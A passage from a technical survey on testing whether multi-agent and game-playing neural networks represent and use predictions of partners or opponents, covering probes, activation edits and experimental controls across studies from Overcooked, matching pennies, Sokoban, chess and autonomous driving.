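Shuffling would be a more direct test for a player. A researcher could give LIAM's trained policy an embedding from an episode with a different partner and see whether its actions change. But the embedding also encodes the partner's current observations, and the policy might be responding to those. Testing the forecast itself requires changing the predicted action without changing the rest of the embedding.

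## Changing the partner or opponent to test the representation

A researcher can also freeze the agent's weights and change the player it faces. If the decoded variable still changes to fit the new co-player, the hidden state must contain something the agent picked up by observing that player, because the weights cannot adapt. New partners exposed the fixed habits of the landmark agents and of Hanabi pairs, but those experiments measured how well the agents played, not what a probe could decode.

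Suppose that A and B play many rounds in the corridors, and that A's memory carries over from one round to the next. Most of A's training partners preferred the left corridor, and so does B. Between two rounds, the researcher replaces B with a lookalike that prefers the right. A probe for B's corridor could then give three different patterns:

| What A's hidden state contains | First round after the swap | Start of later rounds, before B moves |
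|---|---|---|
| A habit stored in the weights | "Left" throughout | "Left" |
| A slow estimate of B's type | Mostly "left" | "Right", once A has seen enough rounds |
| A prediction from B's current movement | "Left" at first, then "right" as B heads that way | "Left" again |

The start of a later round is the most informative moment, because B's position does not yet show where B will go. An agent could also combine the last two by starting each round from its estimate of B's type and correcting that estimate as B moves.

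To swap B mid-episode, the researcher can save the game and continue it twice with the same random seed, once with the old B and once with the new one. A's hidden state stays identical in both copies until A observes B doing something different. If the probe's outputs differ earlier, information about the swap has leaked into the data.

### How quickly an estimate should change

An agent can track its partner well and still respond slowly to a swap. For example, yielding partners might give way in 80% of encounters and stubborn ones in 20%. Each time B gives way, the odds that it is a yielding partner quadruple, and each refusal divides them by four. Starting from even odds, eight yields and two refusals bring the odds to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If a stubborn partner then takes over, an agent that assumes partners never change will need about ten more encounters to return to even odds.

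An agent that assumes a 5% chance of a partner swap between encounters is never more than 95% sure of its partner's type before the next encounter. Two refusals in a row lower that confidence to about 50%. Agents that never experienced a swap in training have no reason to learn to allow for one, so they may recover slowly after a swap even if they estimate a constant partner's type well.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents a cooperative agent that sorts partner strategies into clusters and uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action. After every step, the agent compares these predictions with what the partner did and adjusts the weight of each cluster, using a rule that lets the weights shift if the partner changes strategy partway through.

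### Partner speeds in Overcooked

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether such tracking can emerge without a built-in mechanism. They trained recurrent agents with 128 units in five small kitchen layouts, where the agents could set the partner's job at every step. The partner's cooldowns for preparing ingredients and serving soup came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 during evaluation. Most of the evaluation partners were therefore new, and some were faster or slower than any in training, but partners whose two cooldowns were each 2 or 3 could occur in both.

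The researchers compared this agent with three others:

- an agent without memory
- a recurrent agent trained with a single partner
- a recurrent agent trained with varied partners but unable to set their jobs.

The full agent earned more reward with new partners than either the agent without memory or the single-partner agent. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster.

For the probes, the researchers recorded the three recurrent agents playing 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each layout. The probes did best on the full agent and worst on the one without influence, but the researchers only plotted the accuracies, without giving numbers. The evaluation speeds allow only 25 combinations, so at least 21 of the 46 partners must have had other speeds, presumably from training. The probe scores therefore do not show how well the agent encodes new partners in particular.

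In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the partner in half of the training episodes, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. They then tested the agent in three layouts, using 600-step episodes. At step 300, they replaced a partner that prepared ingredients quickly and served slowly with one that had the opposite speeds. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the agent moved the partner mostly from preparing ingredients to serving. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, the average state for the second half of the episode moved to the region typical of episodes where the partner had the new speeds throughout.

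These results rule out a habit of always assigning the same job. However, each average covers 300 steps, so the averages do not show how quickly the hidden state changed. The researchers also did not report a probe's accuracy after the swap. Because the new partner was always the mirror image of the old one, an agent could also succeed with the rule "if soup slows down, change the partner's job". Swapping in a partner that is slow at both jobs would help test this, because changing its job would not restore production.

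In a third experiment, the agents could observe only their own square, direction and held object. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. The new partners acted at random on at most 10% or at least 90% of steps, so an agent only had to tell good partners from nearly useless ones. The researchers report no probes of these agents.

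### Why influence over the partner matters

An agent that cannot assign jobs has little use for its partner's speeds, which would explain why the probes did worst on that agent. Mon-Williams and colleagues set the agent's own speed to a cooldown of two steps because faster agents learned policies that did not depend on the partner at all, which supports this explanation.

Results from the blind agents suggest that control over the partner is not strictly necessary. These agents could not reassign their partners, which had only one job, but could do more of the work themselves when a partner was unreliable. The important condition seems to be that the agent's best action depends on the partner. The "only" in the paper's title also overstates the probe results, since probes could decode some information about speed even without influence.

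Part of the gap between conditions may come from differences in the evidence each agent received. In the no-influence condition, the partner changed jobs on a schedule, apparently halfway through each episode. Until then, the agent could see how fast the partner was at only one of the two jobs. A probe on the observation history in each condition would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for the available evidence.

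Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a related effect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Agents trained against randomly generated opponents learned to find the best response to each opponent within a 100-round episode. Learning agents trained against both these opponents and other learners came to cooperate with each other. The learners ended up defecting when the researchers told them at the start who they were facing, or removed the varied opponents. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer the opponent from its play was critical. However, they measured only behaviour, and their main test of adaptation used a method that also trains the network to predict the opponent's actions.

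### From a trait to an action

A partner's speed is not an action, and an agent that used it to predict one would have to combine it with the current situation:

P(next action | situation, history) = sum over types of P(type | history) × P(next action | situation, type).

The Overcooked probes tested only for information about the first factor, the partner's type. A partner that last acted three steps ago is about to act if its cooldown is three, but will stay idle for six more steps if its cooldown is nine. The direction it moves depends on its current job and on where the pot and the bowls are. The agent might never predict when the partner will act or which way it will move, because it can assign the right job by comparing the partner's two speeds.

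*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes the second factor explicit by working out how a partner's hidden capabilities limit what the pair can do together. To test whether an ordinary agent represents these capabilities, a researcher could train a probe to predict whether the partner will act on the next step, and score it only across moments when the same number of steps has passed since the partner's last action. The baseline should include the timing of the partner's recent actions, because the partner's cooldown (how long it must wait between actions) can also be inferred from that.

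The prediction horizon matters here too. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the motion of balls connected by springs. Information from an earlier recording of the same system helped more for predictions further ahead. A partner's speed should similarly matter more for predicting where it will be in ten steps than for predicting its next step.

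The agent controls the partner's job, so a probe could predict that the partner will head for the bowls just by decoding the agent's own command to serve soup. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to separate the influence of a system's move from that of the preceding history, for systems that negotiate with people. The experimenter chooses the system's move at random, then compares forecasts of the person's response based on the history and the move, the history alone, and the move alone. Of 106 works whose main evaluation Jiang and Wang could classify, only nine measured a person's response to a move that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of those scored a forecast made without knowing the response.

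In Overcooked, the researcher would assign the partner's job at random. The agent normally gives partners the job they are fast at, so in ordinary recordings it would be hard to separate the effect of the job from that of the partner's speed. The researcher would then fit a separate probe for each job. If the agent's hidden state contains a forecast of how this partner will respond, the probes should beat a baseline given only the assigned job and the current positions.

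### Recognising opponents in matching pennies

Ostrow, Yang and Seo (2022), in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, repeatedly changed the opponent of an agent playing matching pennies. In this game, each player chooses one of two pennies. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The agent's recurrent network had 128 units and received only the agent's last choice and its result.

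The 310 training opponents belonged to three classes. Some repeated a fixed pattern of up to six choices, some chose with probabilities that depended on recent choices and results, and some looked for biases in the agent's play and exploited them. The opponent changed every 150 rounds, and the network received no signal of the change.

After the opponent changed, the agent's winnings adjusted within about 20 rounds. A linear classifier on the hidden state identified the opponent's class with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. The agent then played 450 rounds against other opponents. When opponents from the training classes returned, the classifier still worked without refitting, so the network encoded them in much the same way as before.

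A fixed habit could not produce these results, but a record of the last few rounds might. To reduce the influence of recent rounds in a separate analysis, Ostrow and colleagues let the agent play 50 rounds against an opponent, then fed the network 64 random three-round sequences of choices and results and averaged the hidden states that followed. If the averages for two opponents differ, the difference must come from earlier rounds. The opponents fell into distinct groups in these averages, which is what a more slowly updated estimate of opponent type would produce.

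The classifier may still be detecting the agent's own strategy. The agent should play randomly against an opponent that exploits biases and follow the pattern of one that repeats itself, so the agent's strategy alone could reveal the opponent's class.

An opponent's class also does not determine its next choice, since two pattern players can be about to make different choices. To win more than half of its rounds, the agent has to make choices that correlate with the opponent's next choice, so good play in this game requires at least an implicit forecast. But a probe cannot easily separate that forecast from the agent's own plan, because if the agent wins by matching, "the opponent will choose heads" and "the agent will choose heads" tend to be true in the same rounds.

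**Editing the opponent's class.** The researchers also changed the part of the hidden state that the classifier used, so that it corresponded to a different class of opponent:

new state = s + Wᵀ(c − W s).

Here s is the hidden state, and the rows of W are the classifier's directions, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length one. The vector c contains the desired values along those directions. The edit leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. After the edit, the agent's winnings dropped to the level of random play. The edited directions were perpendicular to those the network converts directly into an action, so the edit must have affected the agent's choices indirectly.

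This is evidence that the agent's play depends on the edited part of its hidden state. It is weaker evidence that this part functions as an estimate of the opponent, because disrupting the network could also make the agent play randomly. The study does not report testing a random edit of the same size, or whether the agent began to play as it would against the other class. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022) reports that adaptive play and a robust encoding of the opponent also developed together during training, but that correlation does not show which caused the other.

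The agent also adapted to opponents from five classes absent from its training. For 129 of these 193 opponents, the averaged hidden state was close to that of a training opponent, so the agent may have treated many of them as familiar. Another 42 were far from the training opponents by both of the study's measures. A classifier trained on three classes can only assign a new opponent to one of those three, so its accuracy on any other class is undefined. A probe for the opponent's next action avoids this problem because every opponent has a next action.

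### Detecting an adversarial goalkeeper

An agent's activations can reveal its opponent's type even when the agent plays badly against that opponent. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) studied a simulated game in which a kicker tries to score past a goalkeeper. Some goalkeepers had learned to confuse the kicker with strange movements, such as contorting on the ground, instead of defending normally.

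Given the kicker's 128 activations at a single time step, the best simple classifier told adversarial goalkeepers from normal ones with about 71% accuracy. A recurrent classifier given the activations from a whole episode was about 98% accurate, and it was equally accurate when given the kicker's raw observations instead.

They then ran the recurrent classifier during play. When it detected an adversarial goalkeeper, the system replaced the goalkeeper's position in the kicker's input with its starting position. This raised the kickers' average win rate from 55.3% to 72.5%. A classifier using raw observations instead of activations raised it to 72.1%, so the activations offered almost no advantage.

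The higher win rate does not show that the kicker had been using information about the goalkeeper's type, because the researchers added both the classifier and the rule for responding to its output. The classifier also predicted only whether the goalkeeper was adversarial, not how it would move.

### A protocol for new co-players

The researcher should hold out some co-players from the agent's training and others only from the probe's. If the probe fails on a partner that the agent has trained with but the probe has not, the problem is probably in the probe. Each group should include some co-players that fall between familiar ones, such as one with a cooldown of eight when the agent has trained with cooldowns of seven and nine. It should also include some that lie outside the familiar range and some that behave entirely differently.

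In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained agents with limited vision to compete for food on a grid, using a built-in predictor of the opponent's destination. Against an unfamiliar opponent that also collected food, these agents had a goal advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 over agents without the predictor. In well-trained scenarios, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that pursued the agent itself. Good results with a new opponent do not prove that the prediction transferred. On the map where the food lay close together, the advantage remained when they blanked out the prediction during play, which suggests that the predictor had mainly made training more stable.

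Whether to retrain the probe depends on the question:

| Probe | What success with new co-players would show |
|---|---|
| Fitted to familiar co-players and then frozen | The agent encodes new co-players in the same way as familiar ones |
| Refitted to new co-players | The information is linearly decodable, perhaps in a different form |
| Fitted to both groups together | One set of probe weights works for both |

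If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the agent may encode new co-players differently, or the original probe may have relied on a shortcut that worked only for familiar ones. The baselines should also be tested both frozen and refitted. A probe for a trait that stays constant for each co-player should never be refitted on only one co-player, because it could then reach 100% accuracy by always giving the same answer. The refitting data has to include several new co-players, and the probe has to be tested on other new ones.

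The researcher can measure how long the probe's accuracy takes to level off with familiar co-players, then give the agent at least twice as long to adapt to new ones. In matching pennies, 100 rounds would be a reasonable start. If the agent's memory resets after every episode, more episodes provide more test data but don't give the agent more time to adapt. The researcher should therefore plot accuracy against the number of steps or encounters since the swap.

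At 70% accuracy, 100 independent test episodes give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and about 525 are needed to reduce it to 2 points. More episodes cannot make up for having few co-players, since a thousand episodes with each of three new partners still show only how the agent handles those three.

Some swaps should replace the co-player with an exact copy of itself, including its memory. If the probe's accuracy drops after these swaps, the swapping procedure is disturbing the game, which could also explain a drop after a swap to a different co-player.

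## Testing whether the prediction drives the agent's own action

Even if a probe correctly predicts what unfamiliar partners will do from an agent's hidden state, the agent may choose its actions without using that information. A study of the board game Hex shows that good play doesn't prove an agent uses such information either.

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges of the board with a chain of pieces wins. A bridge is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces. Lovering, Forde and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, recognises and uses such patterns. They detected the patterns in the network's activations with linear probes. They also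 built boards on which AlphaZero would lose unless it played the move a pattern required. By the end of training, AlphaZero could win with every pattern that helps to connect pieces.

The two successes need not be connected. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler rule, blocking a chain the opponent is about to complete, would fit all of these test boards. They also did not test whether AlphaZero plays the wrong move when its network fails to recognise a pattern. To show that they are connected, a researcher has to change the information inside the network and see whether the move changes.

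### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Suppose the corridor game has only a left and a right corridor, and agent A does best by avoiding agent B. A probe on A's hidden state h computes the score d · h, where d is a direction of length one. A score of 2.2 means a 90% probability that B will go right, and a score of −2.2 means 10%. For example, suppose h has only two units, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2). The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the probe predicts that B will go right.

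**Adding a direction.** The simplest edit moves the hidden state along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + α d.

With α = −4.4, the hidden state becomes (−1.64, −1.52) and the score becomes −2.2, so the probe now decodes "B goes left". If α is too small, the edit may barely affect the rest of the network, and if it is too large, the hidden state ends up far from any that occurred in training and the agent may do almost anything. A sensible choice gives the edited state a score typical of real episodes in which B goes left.

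**Removing a direction by projection.** This edit deletes whatever the hidden state contains along d:

h′ = h − (d · h) d.

In the example, h′ is (−0.32, 0.24) and the score is zero, so the probe gives each corridor 50%. If the average score over many episodes isn't zero, the researcher should set the score to that average instead. With three corridors, the researcher has to remove two directions. The same information may survive elsewhere in the hidden state, so the researcher should fit a new probe after the edit to check that it fails. Even a complete removal may last only one step, because A still sees B and can infer B's corridor again.

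The edit of the opponent's class in the matching-pennies study combined these two methods.

**Copying from a matched episode.** The researcher finds two episodes in which A has the same goal and the same current observation, but B is heading left in one and right in the other. Such pairs can exist if A has a memory and B reached the same square by different routes. The researcher copies activations from the first episode into the second. The network produced these values itself, so there is no α to choose.

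Copying the whole hidden state proves very little, however. If A's action depends only on its memory and its current observation, and the observations are the same, A has to act as it did in the first episode. The two memories may differ in many ways, including A's own plan. A more informative edit copies only the component along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + (d · h_source − d · h) d.

If h_source has a score of −2.2, this edit is the same as adding −4.4 d, but its size comes from a real episode. Researchers can also copy only the activations from a single layer or, if the network has separate activations for each board square, only those for a single square.

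### Where the action should move

Replacing the agent's prediction with a new one should change its action to the best response to the new prediction. In the invented example, A goes left with probability 0.9 when it expects B to go right. Replacing that prediction with "B goes left" should lower the probability to about 0.1. If the edit only damages the network, A might choose at random, going left with probability 0.5.

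Many studies measure the effect of an edit with the KL divergence, which compares the edited action probabilities p′ with the original ones p:

KL = sum over actions of p′(action) × ln[p′(action) / p(action)].

It is zero if the probabilities have not changed and positive otherwise, whichever way they moved:

| Effect of substituting "B goes left" | A's probability of going left | KL divergence (nats) |
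|---|---|---|
| A responds to the new prediction | 0.1 | 1.76 |
| The edit damages the network and A chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The edit makes A more determined to go left | 0.99 | 0.07 |

A positive KL divergence therefore proves little on its own. It is better to make both substitutions in the same recorded states and calculate

P(A goes left | "B goes right" substituted) − P(A goes left | "B goes left" substituted).

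An agent that uses the prediction scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A damaged agent scores zero, and so does an agent that the edit pushes towards the right corridor regardless of the prediction.

Agents don't always find the best response. If A goes left in 30% of ordinary episodes in which B is heading left, an edit that brings A's probability of going left to 0.3 fully reproduces the effect of the prediction. The researcher should report both the best response and what A normally does when its hidden state contains that prediction.

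The criterion also applies only when A's prediction about B could affect its choice of route. If A is already inside the left corridor, or the right one is blocked, no edit to that prediction should change its route. Removing the prediction is a weaker test than substituting a different one, because without any information about B, A might reasonably choose each corridor half the time, and a damaged A might do the same.

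### When the edit changes the agent's own plan

An agent that doesn't predict B's action could still pass this test if the probe decodes B's corridor from A's own plan. In that case, the probe's direction for "B goes left" is actually a direction for "A goes right". Adding it sends A to the right, which is also the best response to B going left.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train A on two versions of the game, with a signal that tells it which version it is playing. In one version, the agents have to take different corridors, and in the other they have to take the same one. The same edit should then have different effects:

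| What the edit changes | Agents should take different corridors | Agents should take the same corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A's prediction, to "B goes left" | A goes right | A goes left |
| A's own plan, to "A goes right" | A goes right | A goes right |

Fitting the probe on a mix of the two versions also helps. If both are equally common and A plays them equally well, A's own corridor no longer indicates B's, so the probe cannot succeed by working out B's corridor from A's plan.

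If the agent has already been trained on one version, the researcher can fit the probe using only episodes where A has the same plan. The researcher can also check the order in which the network's representations change after the edit. The output of a probe for B's corridor should change immediately, but the output of a probe for A's own plan should change only in later layers or at later steps, once the network has processed the substituted prediction.

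### Controls and side effects

The usual control, adding a random direction of the same length, is a weak one because in a hidden state with 2,000 units, a random direction typically has only about 2% of its length along any one direction that the network uses. The effects of random directions can also vary widely, so the researcher should test many and report the whole range.

A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control than a random direction, because activations vary along it in ordinary play and the network is therefore more likely to respond to it. The direction might come from a probe for the time remaining in the episode, or for the position of an object that A doesn't need. If steering with "little time remaining" makes A go right as often as steering with "B goes left" does, the "B goes left" result is no evidence that a prediction about B drives A's action.

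Another control is to apply the edit for B's corridor after B has left the game, when it should have no effect. If A still changes course, the edit is probably affecting A's own plan directly.

An edit aimed at one piece of information can change others, so the researcher should rerun the probes for A's position, A's goal and any other facts A needs. Signs of damage include walking into walls, standing still, choosing actions nearly at random and losing reward in situations that don't involve B. A will probably lose some reward even if the edit works perfectly, because it is responding to a false prediction. If B is in fact going right and the edit makes A expect it on the left, A should go right and collide with B.

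The cleanest measurement is A's first action after the edit, before B can respond. The rest of the episode is harder to interpret because B reacts to what A does. When the edited A turns right, B may see this and go left, which makes the false prediction come true. Results over whole episodes are still worth reporting, but they combine the edit's effect on A with B's response to it.

### Changing an agent's own plan in Sokoban

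The experiment with the box-pushing agent shows how convincing an intervention on an agent's own plan can be. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. In some levels the agent itself travels the route, and in others it has to push a box along it.

The agent's hidden state has a separate set of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the numbers for each square on the short route, where "never" means that the agent will not step there again, or will not push a box from there. They added the probe's direction for moving along the long route to the numbers for one square at its start. They repeated the first edit at every step, and the second until the agent had moved onto the square or pushed the box off it.

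An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. A damaged agent that wandered around or got stuck would fail, so this measure does the same job as the best-response criterion. The team tested 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection, and compared the results with those of randomly initialised probes, whose directions they scaled to a similar length:

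| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well for directions with no meaning, possibly because almost any disturbance on the squares of the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success also varied widely. For the agent's route on the third layer, the standard deviation over five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, larger than their average success rate. A researcher who tried only one could have concluded that random directions almost never work, or that they work most of the time.

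The edited plan is the agent's own, so the network only has to carry it out, whereas it has to work out how to respond to a prediction about a partner. A two-player version could use the same kind of level. The researcher would train probes for the squares that B will enter, then add "B will enter this square" along A's short route. If A uses such predictions to avoid B, it should take the long route. The same edit on squares that neither route crosses should not change A's route.

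### The failed injection in the corridor game

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to extend the Sokoban method to a partner. It is a solo project from 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Its author, Cao, used a similar recurrent network with 32 numbers for each grid square.

Cao probed for agent B's corridor instead of its single steps because he expected such a target to suit more complicated games as well. The probe's F1 score rose from 0.344 to 0.903 by step five, so the decoding seemed to have succeeded. Cao then scaled the probe's weights for one corridor to match the size of agent A's hidden state and added them to that state during an episode.

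A did not change its route. Its action probabilities shifted slightly at the moment of the injection, which gave a positive KL divergence. Of the three corridor directions, only the one for "right" produced a larger shift than a random control vector, 1.35 times as large. The post does not report whether that shift was towards A's best response.

A factor of 1.35 is weak evidence, particularly if Cao used a single random vector, as the post suggests. If the three probe directions were no better than random ones, each of the four vectors would be equally likely to produce the largest shift, so at least one probe direction would beat the control three times out of four.

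Cao thinks the most likely explanation is geometric. A logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts B's corridor, but the policy may depend on other directions in the same hidden state. The hidden state passes through several nonlinear steps before a final layer reduces its 2,016 numbers to 256, and information about B may be spread thinly over many dimensions. Cao adds that choosing a corridor is further removed from the network's step-by-step computations than making a single move, which would make the mismatch worse than in Sokoban.

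One could test this plausible explanation by copying activations from a matched episode, which doesn't require knowing the right direction in advance. If copying the part of A's hidden state that differs between "B goes left" and "B goes right" redirects A, but intervening along the probe's direction does not, that supports the geometric explanation. If neither intervention redirects A at moments when the choice matters, A may not use the information.

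Another possible explanation is that the probe mostly decoded where B was standing, which can't be ruled out without an observation baseline. In that case, the injection gave A's network a position for B that conflicted with what A could see, and the next observation would have corrected the error. Cao seems to have made the injection at a single step, whereas Bush and colleagues repeated theirs.

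A also may not have needed to change its route. A's reward depends on reaching its own goal, and each goal lies at the end of a particular corridor. A should therefore carry on if B is heading for another corridor, and may only need to wait a few steps to avoid a collision if B is heading for the same one. A fair test would use only episodes in which the substituted corridor changes A's best move, and would count waiting as a response.

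Even a successful injection would have been hard to interpret because the two agents shared weights. Cao concludes that future experiments need agents with separate weights.

Cao also tried the method in Overcooked, with agents that other researchers had trained. The agents' recurrent network received the whole kitchen compressed into 64 numbers, with no separate activations for each square. When he injected a direction for the concept "dish", the team's score dropped by 20 points, the usual value of one soup. Because a dish is an object, not a partner's intention, this result is not evidence about whether the agent predicts its partner. The post reports no control for this test either, so the score could have dropped because the injection damaged the network.

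### The opponent's reply in chess

The chess network Leela provides the most detailed evidence on whether a network uses its predictions of future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's best reply and Leela's own next move. They ran the network without external search, so any look-ahead must happen inside it.

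The researchers made a second version of each position by changing a single square or piece. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, because detecting the effect of such a change is more likely to require looking ahead. They then copied the activations of one square, in one layer, from the altered position into the original and measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell.

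In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The control was the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. This effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This control is stricter than a random direction because the other squares also contain real information about the position.

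They also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often connects the third move's destination square to the first move's. Deleting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

The third move, however, is Leela's own. The squares of the second move, the opponent's reply, did not have a similar effect. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, but the team confirmed this overlap did not explain the result.

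Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves share a square and reached the same conclusion. A distinct square for the opponent's second or fourth move had no significant direct effect in any group. Probes nevertheless suggested that the network contains information about both squares. Cruz suggests this information may affect the decision indirectly, in ways that copying one square at a time does not capture.

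Jenner and colleagues suggest that their result may have occurred because the opponent's reply is obvious in most of these puzzles, or because removing the network's prediction of that reply doesn't make its first move any worse. The second reason follows from how the puzzles work, since a winning move that succeeds against the best reply also succeeds against weaker ones. A network that lost its prediction of the reply should therefore still play the same first move.

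These puzzles are therefore poorly suited to testing whether Leela uses its prediction of the opponent. Better positions would contain a tempting move that fails only because of one strong reply. If Leela avoids that move because it predicts the reply, removing the prediction should make Leela more likely to play it. This would still test only Leela's predictions about a strong opponent, because the version of the network in these studies receives just the current board as input and has no record of how a particular opponent has played.

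Cruz also gives an example of an edit that shifts the choice in the expected direction, though again for Leela's own moves. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Nonspecific damage would not usually have this effect.

A prediction can also affect an agent's probabilities without determining its final choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each layer of Leela through its move-selecting output to see which move the network would choose at that point. They found 8,648 puzzles in which this method gave the winning move at an intermediate layer but the full network played something else. In these puzzles, copying activations for the third move still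 lowered the probability of the winning move, though somewhat less than in solved puzzles. The late layers favoured safer play, and when the researchers steered the network away from such play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

An agent in another game might also predict its partner's move and still follow a strong habit. A study that recorded only the chosen action would miss the prediction's influence, so researchers should record the probability the agent assigns to every action.

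### Editing predictions about other vehicles

The driving study does intervene on predictions about others. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues examined three kinds of network: one that imitates recorded drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, which predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. They divided the area around the car into 64 cells. One set of probes predicted which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and a second set did the same for the car itself.

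The study first links prediction errors to collisions. Before a crash, the imitation network's probes pointed clearly to the area close to the car only in the last second, too late to avoid the other vehicle. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern in far fewer crashes. This is a correlation, and a difficult traffic situation could cause both the late prediction and the crash.

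For the intervention, the team edited the activations that represent one other vehicle in an early layer:

g′ = g + α × (average over the four horizons of the probe's direction for the chosen cell).

They then decoded the car's own plan from a later layer. In some tests they placed the other vehicle's predicted path in the car's way, so that the car should change its plan. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, which should improve the plan. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended:

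| Network | Other vehicle placed in the way | Wrong prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

This design has two advantages over the corridor experiment. The researchers edited the activations for the other vehicle, so the edit is less likely to change the car's own plan directly. They also specified what the car should do. The imitation network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up. An average KL divergence would not show this difference.

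But the outcome is another probe's output, and a decoded plan can change without changing the car's next action. The paper reports no test of whether an edited network brakes or changes lanes differently when it drives the car.

The controls are also limited, because the researchers substituted random cells in only a few examples and report no success rate for them. In those examples, the plan sometimes stayed the same and once zigzagged. In the imitation network, the probes for other vehicles had F1 scores below 10%. Chance performance is also low with 64 possible cells, but directions from such weak probes may not correspond closely to a vehicle's future location.

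To complete the test, a researcher could let the edited network drive in the simulator and count how often it brakes when the edit puts another vehicle in its path. They could then make the same number of edits with random cells, and with vehicles too far away to matter, to see how much of the braking comes simply from disturbing the network.

### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025) examines neural activity that two interacting individuals share. The researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice and separated the activity each animal shared with its partner from the activity unique to it. Shared activity also emerged between artificial agents as they began to interact socially. When the researchers disrupted the network components that contributed to this shared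 activity, the agents' social actions fell substantially.

The ablation is evidence that social behaviour in these agents depends on those components, but it doesn't show that the components contain predictions, because two agents can also have similar activity when they respond to the same events or carry out matching actions. To test for a prediction, a researcher would have to change the activity to match a different move by the partner, then check whether the agent chose the best response to that move rather than just interacting less.

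### Beliefs of others in language models

There is clearer evidence from language models that editing information about someone else changes the output. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave models short stories about a character whose belief may be out of date. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while the barista isn't looking. They trained probes on Mistral-7B to decode whether a statement was true and whether the character believed it. In some parts of the network, the probes decoded the character's belief with over 80% accuracy.

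Adding the direction for "the character believes this" had almost no effect, even though the probe could decode the belief. The model's accuracy on questions about the character's false beliefs went from 33% to 30%. The researchers then fitted a probe to both labels at once. Adding its direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, while random directions left it at 33%. This fits Cao's suggestion that the direction a probe finds need not be the one that affects behaviour. It also suggests that in a game, a probe fitted jointly to the agent's own plan and its partner's might give a better direction than one fitted to the partner's plan alone.

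When the character's belief was false, the same method raised accuracy on questions about what the character would do next from 30% to 41%, compared with 29% for random directions.

The side effects show why a higher score on the targeted questions is not enough. On questions about beliefs, Mistral's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when the character's belief was true, partly because the model gave more invalid answers. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% for false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% for true ones. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, compared with 40% for random directions. The edit seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards answering that the character was mistaken, without making it better at telling false beliefs from true ones.

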